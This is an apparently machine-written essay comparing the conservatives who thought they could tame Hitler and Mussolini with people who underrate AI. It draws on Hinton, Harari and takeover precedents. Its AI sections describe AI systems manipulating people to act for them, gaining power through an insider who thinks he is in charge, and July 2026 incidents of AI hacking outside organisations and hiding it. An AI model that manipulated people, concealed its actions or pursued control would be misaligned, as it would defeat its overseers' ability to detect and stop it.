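# Underrating Extremist Leaders and Underrating AI: What the Evidence Shows

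## The comparison and the ideas it depends on

On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany. Hitler's party had no majority in parliament, and he got the post through a bargain with conservatives. They included Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, and Alfred Hugenberg, who led the main nationalist party and owned much of the press. Both expected to control him. Benito Mussolini had come to power in Italy in a similar way. Giovanni Giolitti, a veteran liberal prime minister, let the Fascists onto his electoral lists in 1921, believing that parliament would moderate them, and in October 1922 King Victor Emmanuel III asked Mussolini to form a government. Many of the politicians who helped the two men saw them as crude agitators who had a useful following and could easily be outmanoeuvred.

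People may now be making the same mistake about artificial intelligence. They often dismiss AI systems as mere tools with no goals or strategy of their own (the tool view), or as systems that only recombine patterns from the text they learned from and do not reason or plan (the pattern-matcher view). If these are errors of the kind Papen made, the consequences could be serious. The comparison is between judgements of ability. It does not assume that any AI system resembles Hitler in character or wishes anybody harm, and it does not liken any living person to Papen.

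### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Evidence of Hitler's and Mussolini's political skill was available to the people who dealt with them.
2. Those people discounted the evidence because of the two men's manner, their origins, or the type of person they took them to be.
3. Because they discounted it, they handed the two men power.
4. People who dismiss AI today are doing the same.

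The claims down to the handover of power are about Italy and Germany, and historians can test them against letters, diaries and election results. Only the last line is about AI. It claims that good evidence of AI's skill exists, that the people who dismiss AI discount this evidence for bad reasons, and that power is changing hands as a result. Any of these claims could be false even if the history is right. AI might also be more capable than its critics think even if Papen turned out to have had quite different motives. The history can show how this sort of mistake looks to the people making it, but not that anyone is making it now.

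To underrate an actor is to judge him less able than the evidence available at the time supported, whatever the outcome. By this definition, someone in 1932 who had watched Hitler's party grow from 12 seats in the Reichstag to 230 in four years and still thought him a simpleton probably underrated him, but someone who knew little about him and guessed wrong did not. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that anyone could have foreseen it, makes this distinction easy to miss. A review of William Shirer's history of Nazi Germany in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* makes the related point that people living through the making of a dictatorship can't see it as historians later will. The outcome of AI isn't known yet, so hindsight can neither distort nor settle judgements of it.

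People also make the opposite mistake and overrate a newcomer. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* recalls that newspapers in the mid-1940s warned that "the controlled monster", a room-sized calculator built from vacuum tubes, could soon become "the monster in control" and reduce people to serfs. Someone who had learned from the 1930s never to dismiss a newcomer would have badly misjudged the machine.

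The claim that the low opinion *led to* the handover is probably the hardest to check. Papen and Hugenberg had other reasons for wanting Hitler in the government, and they might have made the same deal even if they had respected him. With AI, a low opinion can also prevent a handover. Someone who thinks that a chatbot merely shuffles words, and gets them wrong half the time, will refuse to let it run anything, if he is consistent. The dangerous low opinion is that the system is able enough to be useful but too simple to need watching, which is roughly what the German conservatives thought of Hitler. So the comparison applies much more to the tool view than to the pattern-matcher view, even though people tend to express the two together.

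Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on a particular day, but there is no single moment of handover to AI. If companies and governments give AI systems power, they will mostly do it through thousands of small decisions about access to accounts, software and budgets, few of which will feel like a transfer of power to the person who makes them. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned against a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But he was talking about systems far beyond human ability, not systems that people underrate. His warning would support the comparison only with the added claim that people will hand power to AI because they underrate it.

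### Ability, aims and leverage

People who call somebody harmless often make three judgements without separating them. The first is about ability, as when a minister says that Hitler can rouse a beer hall but would be lost in a cabinet room. The second is about aims. Giolitti's hope that the Fascists would settle down once they had seats in parliament was at least partly a guess about what they wanted. The third is about leverage, the means of restraint that the judge believes he holds over the actor. An example is the comforting thought that "we can always pull the plug", which *The A.I. Peril*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Moderate Voice, traces back to the computers of the 1950s and 60s.

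A person can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another. A conservative in 1933 could have judged Hitler's abilities correctly, understood that he wanted a dictatorship, and still been wrong to trust the president and the army to stop him. An engineer can be right that a program doesn't want things the way a person does, and wrong about how much it will achieve when somebody gives it a goal. A sceptic can underrate what a program can do and still be right that its operators can switch it off.

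The judgements do depend on each other, however. A zookeeper who underrates a chimpanzee comes to no harm while the lock holds, but he chose the lock for the animal he thought he had. Ability deserves separate attention mainly because a mistake about it tends to distort the estimate of leverage too. Pulling the plug on an AI is an example. The Moderate Voice doubts that anyone could do it in time and relies heavily on the speed of modern computers, which seems like a weak argument, since a fast computer needs electricity as much as a slow one does. The piece also mentions incidents of July 2026 in which AI systems hacked into outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they were doing. These incidents matter more, because an operator has to know when to use the switch, so an AI's skill at concealment makes the switch less useful.

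The comparison concerns strategic capability, the ability to reach goals against or through other actors by planning ahead, bargaining, persuading, timing moves and concealing intentions. This differs from knowledge or education. Hitler had little formal schooling, which was one reason upper-class Germans looked down on him, but his schooling was almost no guide to whether he could play rivals off against each other. Likewise, an AI system could solve difficult mathematics and still bargain badly. Strategic capability can also serve good or bad ends. For example, a negotiator uses it to get a hospital a better price for medicines by hiding how much the hospital would pay.

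### What the AI systems are

The AI discussed here is mostly the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, they split an enormous collection of text into words or parts of words and have the program predict each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers so that similar predictions will be a little more accurate.

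This works because language is so regular. *The Coming Robot Rebellion* (2025), a talk for a general audience, reports that of the 40,409 characters in the first chapter of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, 3,577, or about 9%, are an "e" and only 24 are an "x". A program that learned only those frequencies would produce gibberish with the right proportion of e's. If it also learned which letters tend to follow which, it would produce something like words. Language models use thousands of preceding words, and to guess well from that much text, a program has to capture grammar, style and a great many facts. It also has to handle cases like "418 + 275 =", where the only good guess is the correct sum.

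In the second stage, developers train the model to follow instructions and solve tasks. People rate its answers, or software checks whether a solution works, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When someone types a question, the finished model writes its reply one piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it.

People can agree on all of this and still disagree about what it amounts to. The speaker in *The Coming Robot Rebellion* thinks that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT is pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds, and points to the program's enormous blunders. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of the historian's 2024 book about information networks, calls AI a simulation of thought, while granting that it can learn to interpret X-rays and write very well. The blunders are evidence about ability, but they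 need careful handling because these systems can do well on hard tasks and fail at tasks that people find easy. Robinson's point is about what type of thing the system is, and doesn't settle what it can do, since a program that only simulates thought can still find a tumour. People who conclude that AI can't do much because it isn't really thinking are discounting its skill on the basis of its type, and this is where the comparison with the 1930s is somewhat apt.

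The comparison fits less well when it comes to manner. Hitler and Mussolini struck their social superiors as coarse, which counted against them, whereas language models are fluent and polite, which tends to win them too much credit. The talk mentions a Google employee who concluded that LaMDA, a chat program, was sentient because it had said so. Someone who resists that impression is correcting for a real bias, though he may correct too far.

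An AI agent is a model that has been given a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or an email account, and that takes many steps with little human direction. The model receives the goal and a description of the current situation and writes an action, such as a command to run. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which writes the next action, and this repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. Agents matter for the comparison because a chatbot can influence the world only through the person who reads its answer, while an agent can act on the world directly, so its operator has to think about restraint beforehand.

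### Who has made comparisons of this kind

Nobody seems to have published this exact comparison, which likens people who underrate AI to Papen. Several people have made similar comparisons from different starting points.

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, which language models are built on. In May 2023, just after announcing that he had left Google, he told a conference that AI systems much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them. Such systems might be unable to pull levers themselves, he said, but they could get people to do it. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes his example that someone who can manipulate people can "invade a building in Washington" without ever going there. Hinton did not name a politician. His remark concerns both ability and leverage, because a system that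 can persuade people can act through them. He spoke separately about aims, saying that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find control a useful one, whatever its main goal was. He was describing what systems smarter than people would do, and did not claim that his audience was misjudging the systems of 2023. By his own account, he had underrated computer models himself, having long thought them less powerful than the brain before changing his mind.

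Yuval Noah Harari comes nearer to the German case. In *Nexus* he asks why people keep summoning powers that they cannot then control. He uses Germany in 1933 as an example, asking why Germans voted for Hitler when most of them were not psychopaths. His answer concerns how large networks of people cooperate and the information that holds them together. This is an argument about voters, who were not the people who took Hitler for a fool. Another passage of the book, which Newwz Space reposted, is closer to Papen's case. Harari argues there that an AI's easiest way to seize power would be "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius", after the Roman emperor who came to depend on the commander of his guard. As in 1933, the outsider gains power through an insider who believes that he is in charge.

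At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 Harari told a story that is closer still. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) records it. Vortigern, a British king of the fifth century, was short of soldiers against the Picts and the Scots and brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries, who did the fighting, decided that they liked the country, and took it. People understand this danger with human mercenaries, Harari said, in the account that TeamDay's *Yuval Noah Harari* gives, and fail to see it with AI. He blamed a habit of mind, which The Christian Post quotes: "We always think that we can just use these things as tools." AI, he argued, is an agent, a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. (He uses "agent" more broadly than engineers do. He means anything that learns and makes its own decisions.)

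This is the nearest parallel to the four-step argument, but it differs in an important way. Vortigern recognized that the Anglo-Saxons could fight, which is why he hired them. In the story, which is at least half legend, he misjudges what they want and his power to send them home. Harari's warning is therefore about AI's aims and people's power over it, and a reader could accept it without believing that people misjudge what AI can do.

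The same holds for most of the other precedents that writers on AI risk collect. One catalogue, published online in January 2026, matches thirteen ways superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could go wrong with historical cases. It includes Cortés and Pizarro, the Praetorian Guard, the slave soldiers who took over Egypt, and the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India. It covers Nazi Germany's propaganda, camps and attack on the Soviet Union, but not the bargain that put Hitler in office. Perhaps the closest it comes to a case of underrating is a business example. IBM treated the operating system of its personal computer as a commodity, licensed it from a small firm called Microsoft, and then lost control of the market it had created. Even there, IBM misjudged the value of a product more than the cunning of a rival.

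Other writers who discuss AI alongside Hitler or the twentieth century make different points. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026), the broadcaster Glenn Beck imagines Hitler with today's surveillance technology, so AI is the dictator's tool. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) calls the atomic bomb "the most obvious historical analogy". As a historian of modern Europe, he knows about 1933, but he was asking whether a disaster would push governments to cooperate, and Hiroshima fits that question better.

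A more general doubt applies to all these parallels. Butterick argues in *Domination* that people imagine AI as being like themselves and so stay alert mainly to versions of risks they have met before. A reader with Hitler in mind will look for something that makes speeches, gathers followers and asks for office, and may miss an AI system that does none of this. Butterick borrows a different case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some ten million years ago the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and humans now control the conditions in which gorillas live. The difference in ability was enough to bring this about, without any gorilla misjudging a human's character or striking a bargain with one.

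## How Papen, Hugenberg and others judged Hitler

By January 1933 the German conservatives had dealt with Hitler for years, so whether they underrated him depends on what they had seen him do and how they interpreted it. He became chancellor, the head of government, without a majority in the Reichstag, the parliament. The president appointed the chancellor, and Paul von Hindenburg, a field marshal of the First World War, had been president since 1925. A chancellor normally needed the Reichstag's support, but the constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and dissolve the Reichstag, and from 1930 Hindenburg's chancellors governed largely by decree. According to *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter Papen und Schleicher*, a study of the emergency plans of 1932, these chancellors depended entirely on the president's confidence. A few people with access to Hindenburg, who was in his eighties,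 could therefore put a government in office or bring it down.

Hitler's National Socialists, or Nazis, had a private army, the brown-shirted SA. Hugenberg's German National People's Party was much smaller, wanted an authoritarian state, and was close to the Stahlhelm, a veterans' league led by Franz Seldte. The Centre was the Catholic party, and the Social Democrats and Communists made up the left. Prussia, by far the largest German state, had its own government, whose interior minister commanded the state police.

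### The offer that Hitler refused

General Kurt von Schleicher, who ran the army's political affairs, was a leading advocate of the taming concept, the plan to contain Hitler by giving him office among conservative ministers. In the spring of 1932 he arranged for Papen to become chancellor and bargained with Hitler to get the Nazis to tolerate the new government. According to Papen's memoirs, excerpted in Alpha History's *The appointment of Franz von Papen as chancellor*, Schleicher told him that the government would lift a recent ban on the SA and call new elections, and that in return the Nazis "would give the cabinet their tacit support".

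Godfrey (2026) points out in *Conservatives and Nazis in Weimar Germany* that Hitler refused to put his promise to Schleicher in writing. Papen's government lifted the ban and called the elections. On 31 July the Nazis won 37.3 per cent of the vote and became the largest party, and Hitler then turned on Papen. Schleicher had made his concessions first and couldn't enforce the promise. The diplomat Harry Kessler, whose diary Godfrey quotes, noted that Schleicher was talking "to too many and too much" about how he would deal with Hitler.

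Supporters of the taming concept saw that Hitler could draw crowds, but most of them seem to have assumed that this was all he could do. Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, met him in January 1931 and was so impressed by his power as a propagandist that he urged the chancellor to bring the Nazis into a coalition. He thought sharing responsibility might have kept them within reasonable bounds. The army wanted the movement because it hoped to turn the SA into recruits, according to the editors' introduction to *Arnold Brecht on Paul von Hindenburg, Franz von Papen* (Brecht, 1967), an extract from a senior civil servant's memoirs.

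On 13 August 1932 Hindenburg received Hitler to discuss a place in the government. Papen had offered Hitler the vice-chancellorship. Meissner, the head of the president's office, recorded that Hitler claimed the chancellorship and the key cabinet posts (*Otto Meissners Protokoll des zweiten Treffens zwischen Hitler und Hindenburg*, 1932). Godfrey quotes the demand as "the full and complete leadership of government and state for himself and his party". Hindenburg refused. Papen testified at Nuremberg that the attempt to bring the Nazis into responsible government had failed at this point (Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project).

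Hitler's refusal of the vice-chancellorship in August 1932 could reasonably be read as a blunder or as a shrewd decision. His party was full of men who wanted jobs, and he had turned down the second-highest office in the government and got nothing in return. But he may have understood that a vice-chancellor without the president's trust would have little power. His aims were much clearer than his ability. He had told the president to his face that he would not be a junior partner, which the taming concept required him to be.

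When the new Reichstag met a month later, on 12 September, the Communists moved a vote of no confidence in Papen. Hindenburg had already signed a decree dissolving the house, but Papen had left it behind because he expected somebody to object to the motion. Nobody did, so Papen sent for the decree and asked for the floor. Hermann Göring, the Nazi whom the deputies had just chosen to preside, pretended not to see him and went ahead with the vote. The Nazis voted with the Communists, and Papen lost overwhelmingly. He still got his dissolution, but the vote should have warned him against relying on an understanding with the Nazis.

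### What people could know by January 1933

In the new elections on 6 November the Nazis fell to 33.1 per cent, losing about two million votes and 34 of their 230 seats. This was the best evidence for dismissing Hitler, and it was good evidence. He had campaigned as hard as he could and lost ground for the first time in years. The party was short of money. The editors' introduction to *Banker Kurt Baron von Schröder's Report on a Meeting*, a banker's sworn account of Hitler's talks with Papen, even describes signs that the party and the SA were in danger of dissolving. Hitler had also failed to take power by force in Munich in 1923 and had now failed to get it by bargaining.

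The next ten weeks added evidence on the other side:

- In December Schleicher, who had replaced Papen as chancellor, tried to split the Nazis. He hoped to win over Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation and wanted to enter the government. Strasser resigned all his party offices on 8 December. Hitler took over the organisation himself, rallied the other leaders behind him, and lost almost nobody.
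- On 4 January 1933 Hitler met Papen at Schröder's house in Cologne. According to Schröder, Papen suggested that the two of them lead a government together. Hitler replied with a long speech in which he said that Papen's followers could join *his* government if they supported his policy, including the removal of Social Democrats, Communists and Jews from leading positions.
- On 15 January the tiny state of Lippe voted. Hitler and his best speakers had spent much of the campaign there, addressing villages that national politicians rarely visited. The Nazis got about 39.5 per cent, which was less than they had won there in July but more than in November, and their newspapers presented it as proof that the movement was rising again.

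Lippe had only about 100,000 voters, and any party that sent its national leaders there for days could have expected to gain, so the result was almost worthless as a measure of public opinion. It is better evidence of Hitler's sense of timing, since he needed a victory in the middle of secret negotiations and found a place where he could get one. Schröder's account also needs caution, because he had arranged the meeting, sympathised with the Nazis and was speaking to American investigators after the war. But he had no obvious reason to invent the sentence about removing Jews and Social Democrats, which reflects badly on both him and Papen.

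An election result shows how many people support a party, and by that measure Hitler was weaker in January 1933 than in August 1932. Strategic capability shows in what a leader does with the support he has. Hitler had kept a shrinking, nearly bankrupt party together, while two chancellors failed to build any following in the Reichstag. The election results supported a conservative who said in January 1933 that the Nazis had probably passed their peak, but they were not evidence that Hitler would be easy to handle.

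The Nazis' decline seems a poor reason for giving Hitler office, since the conservatives could have waited if the movement was falling apart. Papen's haste had more to do with Schleicher, whom he blamed for his fall from power and wanted to replace, and with Hindenburg's unwillingness to let Schleicher rule without parliament.

### The bargain of January 1933

The diary of Reinhold Quaatz, a Reichstag deputy who sat in on many of Hugenberg's negotiations, records some of the conservatives' private talk. It is better evidence than the memoirs because Quaatz wrote it before he knew how things would end. Around 21 January, he and Hugenberg went to see Otto Meissner, the head of the president's office. Quaatz noted that Hindenburg's main objection to Hitler was that Hitler did not feel bound by any promise he gave. Quaatz agreed, writing that "they are nihilists."

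On 25 January a friend of Papen's told Quaatz that Papen, Hugenberg, Seldte and the head of the landowners' league all privately did not want Hitler as chancellor, but that none of them wanted to take the risk of stopping him. On the 27th Hugenberg demanded that Göring not get the Prussian interior ministry and that his own men become the chancellery's top official and the government press chief. Hitler angrily refused. He also refused Hugenberg's proposal to "neutralise" the Prussian police by keeping them out of either party's hands. Quaatz understood why the Nazis wanted the police, writing on the 28th that they would use them to drive the Communists out of the Reichstag and off the streets by force. The next day he wrote that if the party went in with Hitler it would have to tame him, and that otherwise it was finished, whether Hitler seized power or failed.

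Judging by these notes, Hugenberg and Quaatz did not take Hitler for a fool. They correctly identified control of the police as the decisive point, and two days later Göring had it. Quaatz explained that Hugenberg was determined to be in the government but could neither form nor lead one.

In *Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President*, an affidavit for the Nuremberg investigators, Meissner (1945) said that President Hindenburg hesitated until the end of January and wanted Papen back as chancellor. Papen won him over by arguing that the ministers from the other right-wing parties would restrict Hitler's freedom of action, and by warning that if he and Hindenburg missed this chance, the Nazis might revolt and start a civil war. The two arguments fit together awkwardly, since Papen was presenting Hitler as dangerous enough to start a civil war but manageable by a few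 cabinet colleagues.

The president's son Oskar, who served as his adjutant, had opposed the Nazis. Insiders called him "the son not foreseen in the constitution", according to *The Death of Democracy*, a history of these years. Late in January he and Meissner took a taxi, to avoid attention, to the house of Joachim von Ribbentrop, a Nazi wine merchant, where Hitler asked to speak to Oskar alone and they talked for about an hour. In the taxi home Oskar said only that there was no help for it and the Nazis would have to come into the government. Meissner thought Hitler had him "under his spell", though he admitted that he did not know what they had said. Meissner had been in the middle of these negotiations and in 1945 had every reason to put the responsibility on Papen and Oskar. Still, the basic story is that Hitler changed a hostile man's mind in private, a skill the conservatives did not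 think they had to worry about.

Schleicher asked Hindenburg for emergency powers to fight the Nazis, the same policy he had helped bring down Papen for proposing a few weeks earlier. Hindenburg refused, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January.

### The morning of 30 January

The makeup of the new cabinet reflected the conservatives' belief that they could control Hitler. The only other Nazis in it were Göring and Wilhelm Frick. Conservatives held the remaining posts, with Hugenberg taking the economics and agriculture ministries. Papen, as vice-chancellor, was to be present whenever Hitler reported to the president. Papen's defence at Nuremberg (Nuremberg Trials Project) called the post a "counterpoise" to the chancellor that relied on controlling what Hindenburg heard. Ritthaler (1960) writes in *Eine Etappe auf Hitlers Weg zur ungeteilten Macht* that Hindenburg agreed to Hitler's appointment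 as chancellor because he believed he had "framed" him firmly enough to keep him from using the machinery of the state as he liked. Zerback, in *Triumph der Gewalt*, suggests that the conservatives failed to frame Hitler even in the official photograph.

Ritthaler adds that Hitler was well aware of the intention. He had learned in August how strongly Hindenburg opposed a party dictatorship, so he accepted the limits at first and later set about removing them.

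Hugenberg's real strength was his 51 seats in the Reichstag. The government needed them for a majority, whether it brought in the Centre or excluded the Communists. Even before the swearing-in, Hitler wanted new elections, because he expected the Nazis to win a majority alone and no longer need Hugenberg. According to participants' later accounts, the ministers were already waiting in Meissner's office when Hugenberg refused to agree to elections. Hitler gave his solemn word that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the result, but Hugenberg still refused. Papen pressed him, and the argument ended only when Meissner came in to tell them that they could not keep the president waiting. The ministers took their oaths with Hugenberg's objection unresolved.

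That afternoon Hitler gave his partners a choice between dissolving the Reichstag and bringing in the Centre. Hugenberg had insisted on keeping the Centre out, and Quaatz and others feared that Hitler and the Centre together would sideline their party. Hugenberg's opposition to the Centre therefore ruled out the only alternative to the elections he was trying to prevent. By the evening of 1 February the Centre had apparently declined, and Hitler had secured the dissolution.

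Ritthaler calls the new elections Hugenberg's first defeat. It is probably the clearest case of underrating in the story. Hugenberg understood what the elections were for, and only nine days earlier he had heard Meissner's account of Hindenburg's complaint about Hitler's promises. He still joined the cabinet with only Hitler's promise to protect him.

### The famous remarks

People usually illustrate the conservatives' mistake with three quotations. They come from different sources, none of which was written on the day the words were spoken.

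Papen's boast is the best attested of these judgments. He is supposed to have told a critic that he had Hindenburg's confidence and that within two months they would have pushed Hitler "so far into the corner that he'll squeal". Ullrich's *Adolf Hitler* (Zeit Online, 2017) quotes the remark without giving a source. It comes from notes by the critic himself, Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a Pomeranian landowner in Hugenberg's party, which a German journal printed in 1959, long after his death. Kleist heard the remark firsthand, but he despised the bargain with Hitler and had no reason to make Papen sound cautious. Historians generally accept the remark, and it agrees with everything else known about Papen's confidence that month, including what he told Hindenburg.

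The evidence for "We've hired him" is weaker. Papen supposedly said it to somebody who warned him that he was putting himself in Hitler's hands. The line seems to come from the 1951 memoirs of Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, the finance minister in the same cabinet. He published it 18 years after the event, having served Hitler until 1945, and may have been glad to show that somebody else had been the fool. Many histories repeat the line, and it's plausible, but no important conclusion depends on it because the boast about the corner supports the same point and is better sourced.

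The remark attributed to Hugenberg is doubtful. Just after Hitler's appointment, he is supposed to have told Carl Goerdeler, the mayor of Leipzig, that he had committed the greatest stupidity of his life by allying himself with the greatest demagogue in world history. The remark appears to have reached print only after the war, through Goerdeler's biographer, when nobody could ask Goerdeler about it because the Nazis had executed him in 1945. Jones (1992) made the phrase famous among English-speaking readers with *The greatest stupidity of my life*, an article on Hugenberg's part in forming the cabinet. Ullrich finds the remark hard to believe, because Hugenberg was as convinced as Papen that he could steer Hitler.

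There is evidence both for and against taking Hugenberg's reported remark at face value. Goerdeler was in touch with Hugenberg's circle that week, and its members intended him for a senior post in the labour ministry. According to Ritthaler, Hugenberg had joined the cabinet only after long resistance and openly showed his distrust from the start. But Quaatz spent time with Hugenberg on the evening of 30 January and found him busy with the state's shareholdings and with who should run them. A few days later Quaatz wrote that Hugenberg was collecting ministries the way a company director collects seats on boards. This does not sound like a man in despair over his mistake. He may have made the remark and not meant it for long, or Goerdeler may have sharpened it afterwards. The remark is not enough to show that Hugenberg recognised his error within a day.

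### Observers without a stake

Papen and Hugenberg wanted something from Hitler, which might explain why they convinced themselves they could manage him. Many people who wanted nothing from him made similar judgements.

The American journalist Dorothy Thompson interviewed Hitler late in 1931 and published the result the next year as *I Saw Hitler!* She wrote that she had expected to meet the future dictator of Germany, and in less than a minute was sure that she had not. She was struck by his "startling insignificance". She was judging his manner in a hotel room, as an experienced interviewer might judge any politician's, and it told her very little about what he could do as the leader of a party. The Nazis expelled her from Germany in 1934.

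After Hitler's appointment, most commentators judged his position by the make-up of the cabinet. A few days later The New York Times reported that people in Berlin generally saw the cabinet as an ingenious way for Hindenburg's men to watch the Nazi leader, whom they considered "a prisoner of von Papen, Hugenberg, and 'the Generals'". *Hitler Becomes Chancellor* (1933), from German History in Documents and Images, quotes the passage. Ullrich's article shows how widespread this view was. Kessler recorded on 31 January that a friend saw Hitler as the prisoner of Hugenberg and Papen, and within days Kessler himself wrote that Hitler had been tricked and was bound hand and foot. The Social Democrat Kurt Schumacher called Hitler a "decoration piece" and said that he might make the speeches, but Hugenberg would act.

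Schumacher opposed everyone in the cabinet, so he had no motive to flatter either side. His mistake came from a theory common on the left, that fascists worked for landowners and industrialists. The journalist Sebastian Haffner, then a law clerk in Berlin, felt an "icy horror" when he heard of Hitler's appointment. That evening he and his father agreed that the government would not last long and was no cause for alarm.

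Haffner's case also makes it harder to say how much the judgements of Hitler were about his ability. Many of these people thought that he was clever enough but had walked into a trap. They overestimated his partners' leverage over him, perhaps because they underrated his ability to get out.

### The people who judged better

Kleist-Schmenzin was the most determined conservative critic. He had written against the Nazis in 1932, and in January 1933 he pressed Hugenberg to deny publicly that he would join a Hitler cabinet, but Hugenberg refused. Godfrey quotes Kleist-Schmenzin's warning that nobody who boards an express train with a deranged driver should imagine that he can take over the controls. Godfrey doesn't say when he made the remark, so it may date from before Hitler's appointment or from later, as events unfolded. His general position is clear without it, because Quaatz noted on 22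 January that he had received an angry letter in which Kleist-Schmenzin criticised Hugenberg and said the party should keep away from both Schleicher and the Nazis.

Kleist-Schmenzin had seen that the weak point of the plan to tame Hitler was its controls. If Hitler became chancellor and ignored the rules, the number of other ministers around him would make little difference. But Kleist-Schmenzin, who was no democrat, wanted an authoritarian government without any mass support, and Quaatz asked what its authority was supposed to rest on. Hugenberg could reasonably reject this alternative without thinking any better of Hitler. Kleist-Schmenzin went on opposing the regime, joined the plot to kill Hitler in July 1944, and was executed in April 1945.

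Other warnings came from people with less influence. After Hitler's appointment, Julius Elbau, editor of the liberal Vossische Zeitung, wrote of "a dangerous experiment", although he too stressed that the cabinet was not Hitler's alone. The most quoted prediction is a letter to Hindenburg in which General Erich Ludendorff, who had marched with Hitler in 1923, supposedly wrote that this accursed man would cast the country into the abyss. The letter was probably invented later. The historian Lothar Gruchmann investigated it in the 1990s and concluded that it never existed.

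### How the restraints failed

The view that Hitler was a prisoner lasted a few weeks. In late March 1933, Time magazine reported that he had frightened his opponents more thoroughly in two weeks than Mussolini had in his first two years in office. The conservatives' means of restraining him, which had looked strong on paper, failed separately. Each depended on a person Hitler could win over, frighten or isolate.

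The army minister, Werner von Blomberg, was unexpectedly friendly to Hitler. Hugenberg tried to place one of his own deputies beside him as a watchdog and failed. According to Ritthaler, Hindenburg got over his dislike of Hitler surprisingly fast. This mattered most, because Papen's position rested on the president. By the end of April Papen no longer had to be present when Hitler reported to Hindenburg, and Göring had replaced Papen as head of the Prussian government. In March the Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, even against the constitution. In Nuremberg testimony reproduced by the Nuremberg Trials Project, Papen said he had tried to keep a presidential veto over such laws, but Meissner, speaking for the president's office, had not thought the president's involvement essential.

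Hugenberg stayed in the cabinet until June, and Ritthaler's account of his fall best shows Hitler's methods. After the elections of 5 March, the Nazis had a majority only if they excluded the Communists, so Hugenberg still had some leverage. The Enabling Act would also lapse if another government replaced the existing one, and his resignation might have counted as that. Hitler therefore needed him to leave quietly or stay without his party.

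Hugenberg planned to make himself untouchable by rescuing the economy, so he handed the party to a deputy and concentrated on his ministries. Ritthaler points out that the plan was flawed because Nazi propaganda could ignore small successes and credit large ones to Hitler. In June Hugenberg gave the Nazis an opening by submitting a memorandum at an economic conference in London that asked for colonies and land for settlement. The German side disowned it in the press as his private opinion. While he was away, prominent members of his party went over to Hitler. On 21 June the police broke up the party's youth and defence groups nationwide, on the pretext that Communists and Social Democrats had infiltrated them. On the same day Hitler assured Hugenberg that he wished to keep to the agreement of 30 January.

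Two days later Hugenberg took his complaint about London to the cabinet, where conservatives outnumbered Nazis and the plan to tame Hitler had its best chance of working. Hitler turned him down in the friendliest manner, and the conservative ministers agreed with Hitler. Hugenberg had already sent a former party leader to East Prussia to ask for the president's help. The envoy met the president's son, Oskar von Hindenburg, who showed "very little understanding" and praised the Nazis' work in government.

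On 27 June Hugenberg brought Hitler his resignation and said his party would stand aside without opposing the government. Hitler tried to persuade him to stay on as an individual minister. When that failed, he threatened Hugenberg's followers and companies. The threats were mostly unnecessary, because Hugenberg's colleagues had negotiated with Frick that morning, without his knowledge, over winding up the party. Its executive then voted 56 to 4 to dissolve it. Ritthaler doubts that a braver stand would have stopped Hitler by then, given how little strength the party had left.

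Papen stayed in office for another year. On 17 June 1934, with Hindenburg's encouragement, he gave a speech at the University of Marburg against the regime's excesses. Two weeks later, in the purge known as the Night of the Long Knives, the Nazis put him under house arrest, ransacked his office and murdered several of his associates. They also killed Schleicher and his wife. Hindenburg died on 2 August. By the end of August, Papen had accepted a post as Hitler's envoy in Vienna.

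## How Giolitti and other Italian liberals judged Mussolini

Giovanni Giolitti had a better excuse than Papen. He entered the Italian parliament in 1882 and was prime minister five times between 1892 and 1921 (Di Scala, 2020, *Giolitti, Giovanni*). For most of that time he had successfully turned opponents into supporters, and he was taking the same approach when he put Fascists on his electoral lists in 1921.

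### The method that had worked

Trasformismo was the Italian liberal practice of absorbing opponents into shifting parliamentary majorities. The name dates from the early 1880s, when Prime Minister Agostino Depretis, a man of the left, invited conservatives who wished to "transform" themselves to join him. The liberals had no disciplined parties, and most deputies were local notables with their own followings. A prime minister built a majority by offering them ministries, public works, or help at the next election from the prefect, the government's agent in each province.

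Giolitti tried the method on whole movements. In 1903 he offered a cabinet post to Filippo Turati, the leading moderate Socialist. Turati refused, but his wing of the party often worked with Giolitti's governments, which tolerated strikes and passed social laws. In 1912 Giolitti gave nearly all men the vote. In the next election, many liberals kept their seats because Catholics, who had no party yet, agreed to vote for them.

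He also had two recent successes. When metalworkers occupied factories across northern Italy in September 1920, industrialists wanted him to send troops, but he waited until the two sides were ready to settle. The second was at Fiume, an Adriatic port that the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio had seized in 1919 with mutinous soldiers and nationalist volunteers. Giolitti signed a treaty with Yugoslavia that made Fiume a free state, and at Christmas 1920 he sent in the army and navy. A warship shelled D'Annunzio's palace, and he gave up within days. Mussolini, who had loudly supported D'Annunzio's occupation, accepted the treaty and did nothing to help him.

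Giolitti could reasonably conclude that he could work with Mussolini. But the government had solved the problem at Fiume with force, not trasformismo. This was evidence that a nationalist adventure would collapse if the government was willing to shoot, and Giolitti never applied that lesson to the Fascists.

### The National Bloc

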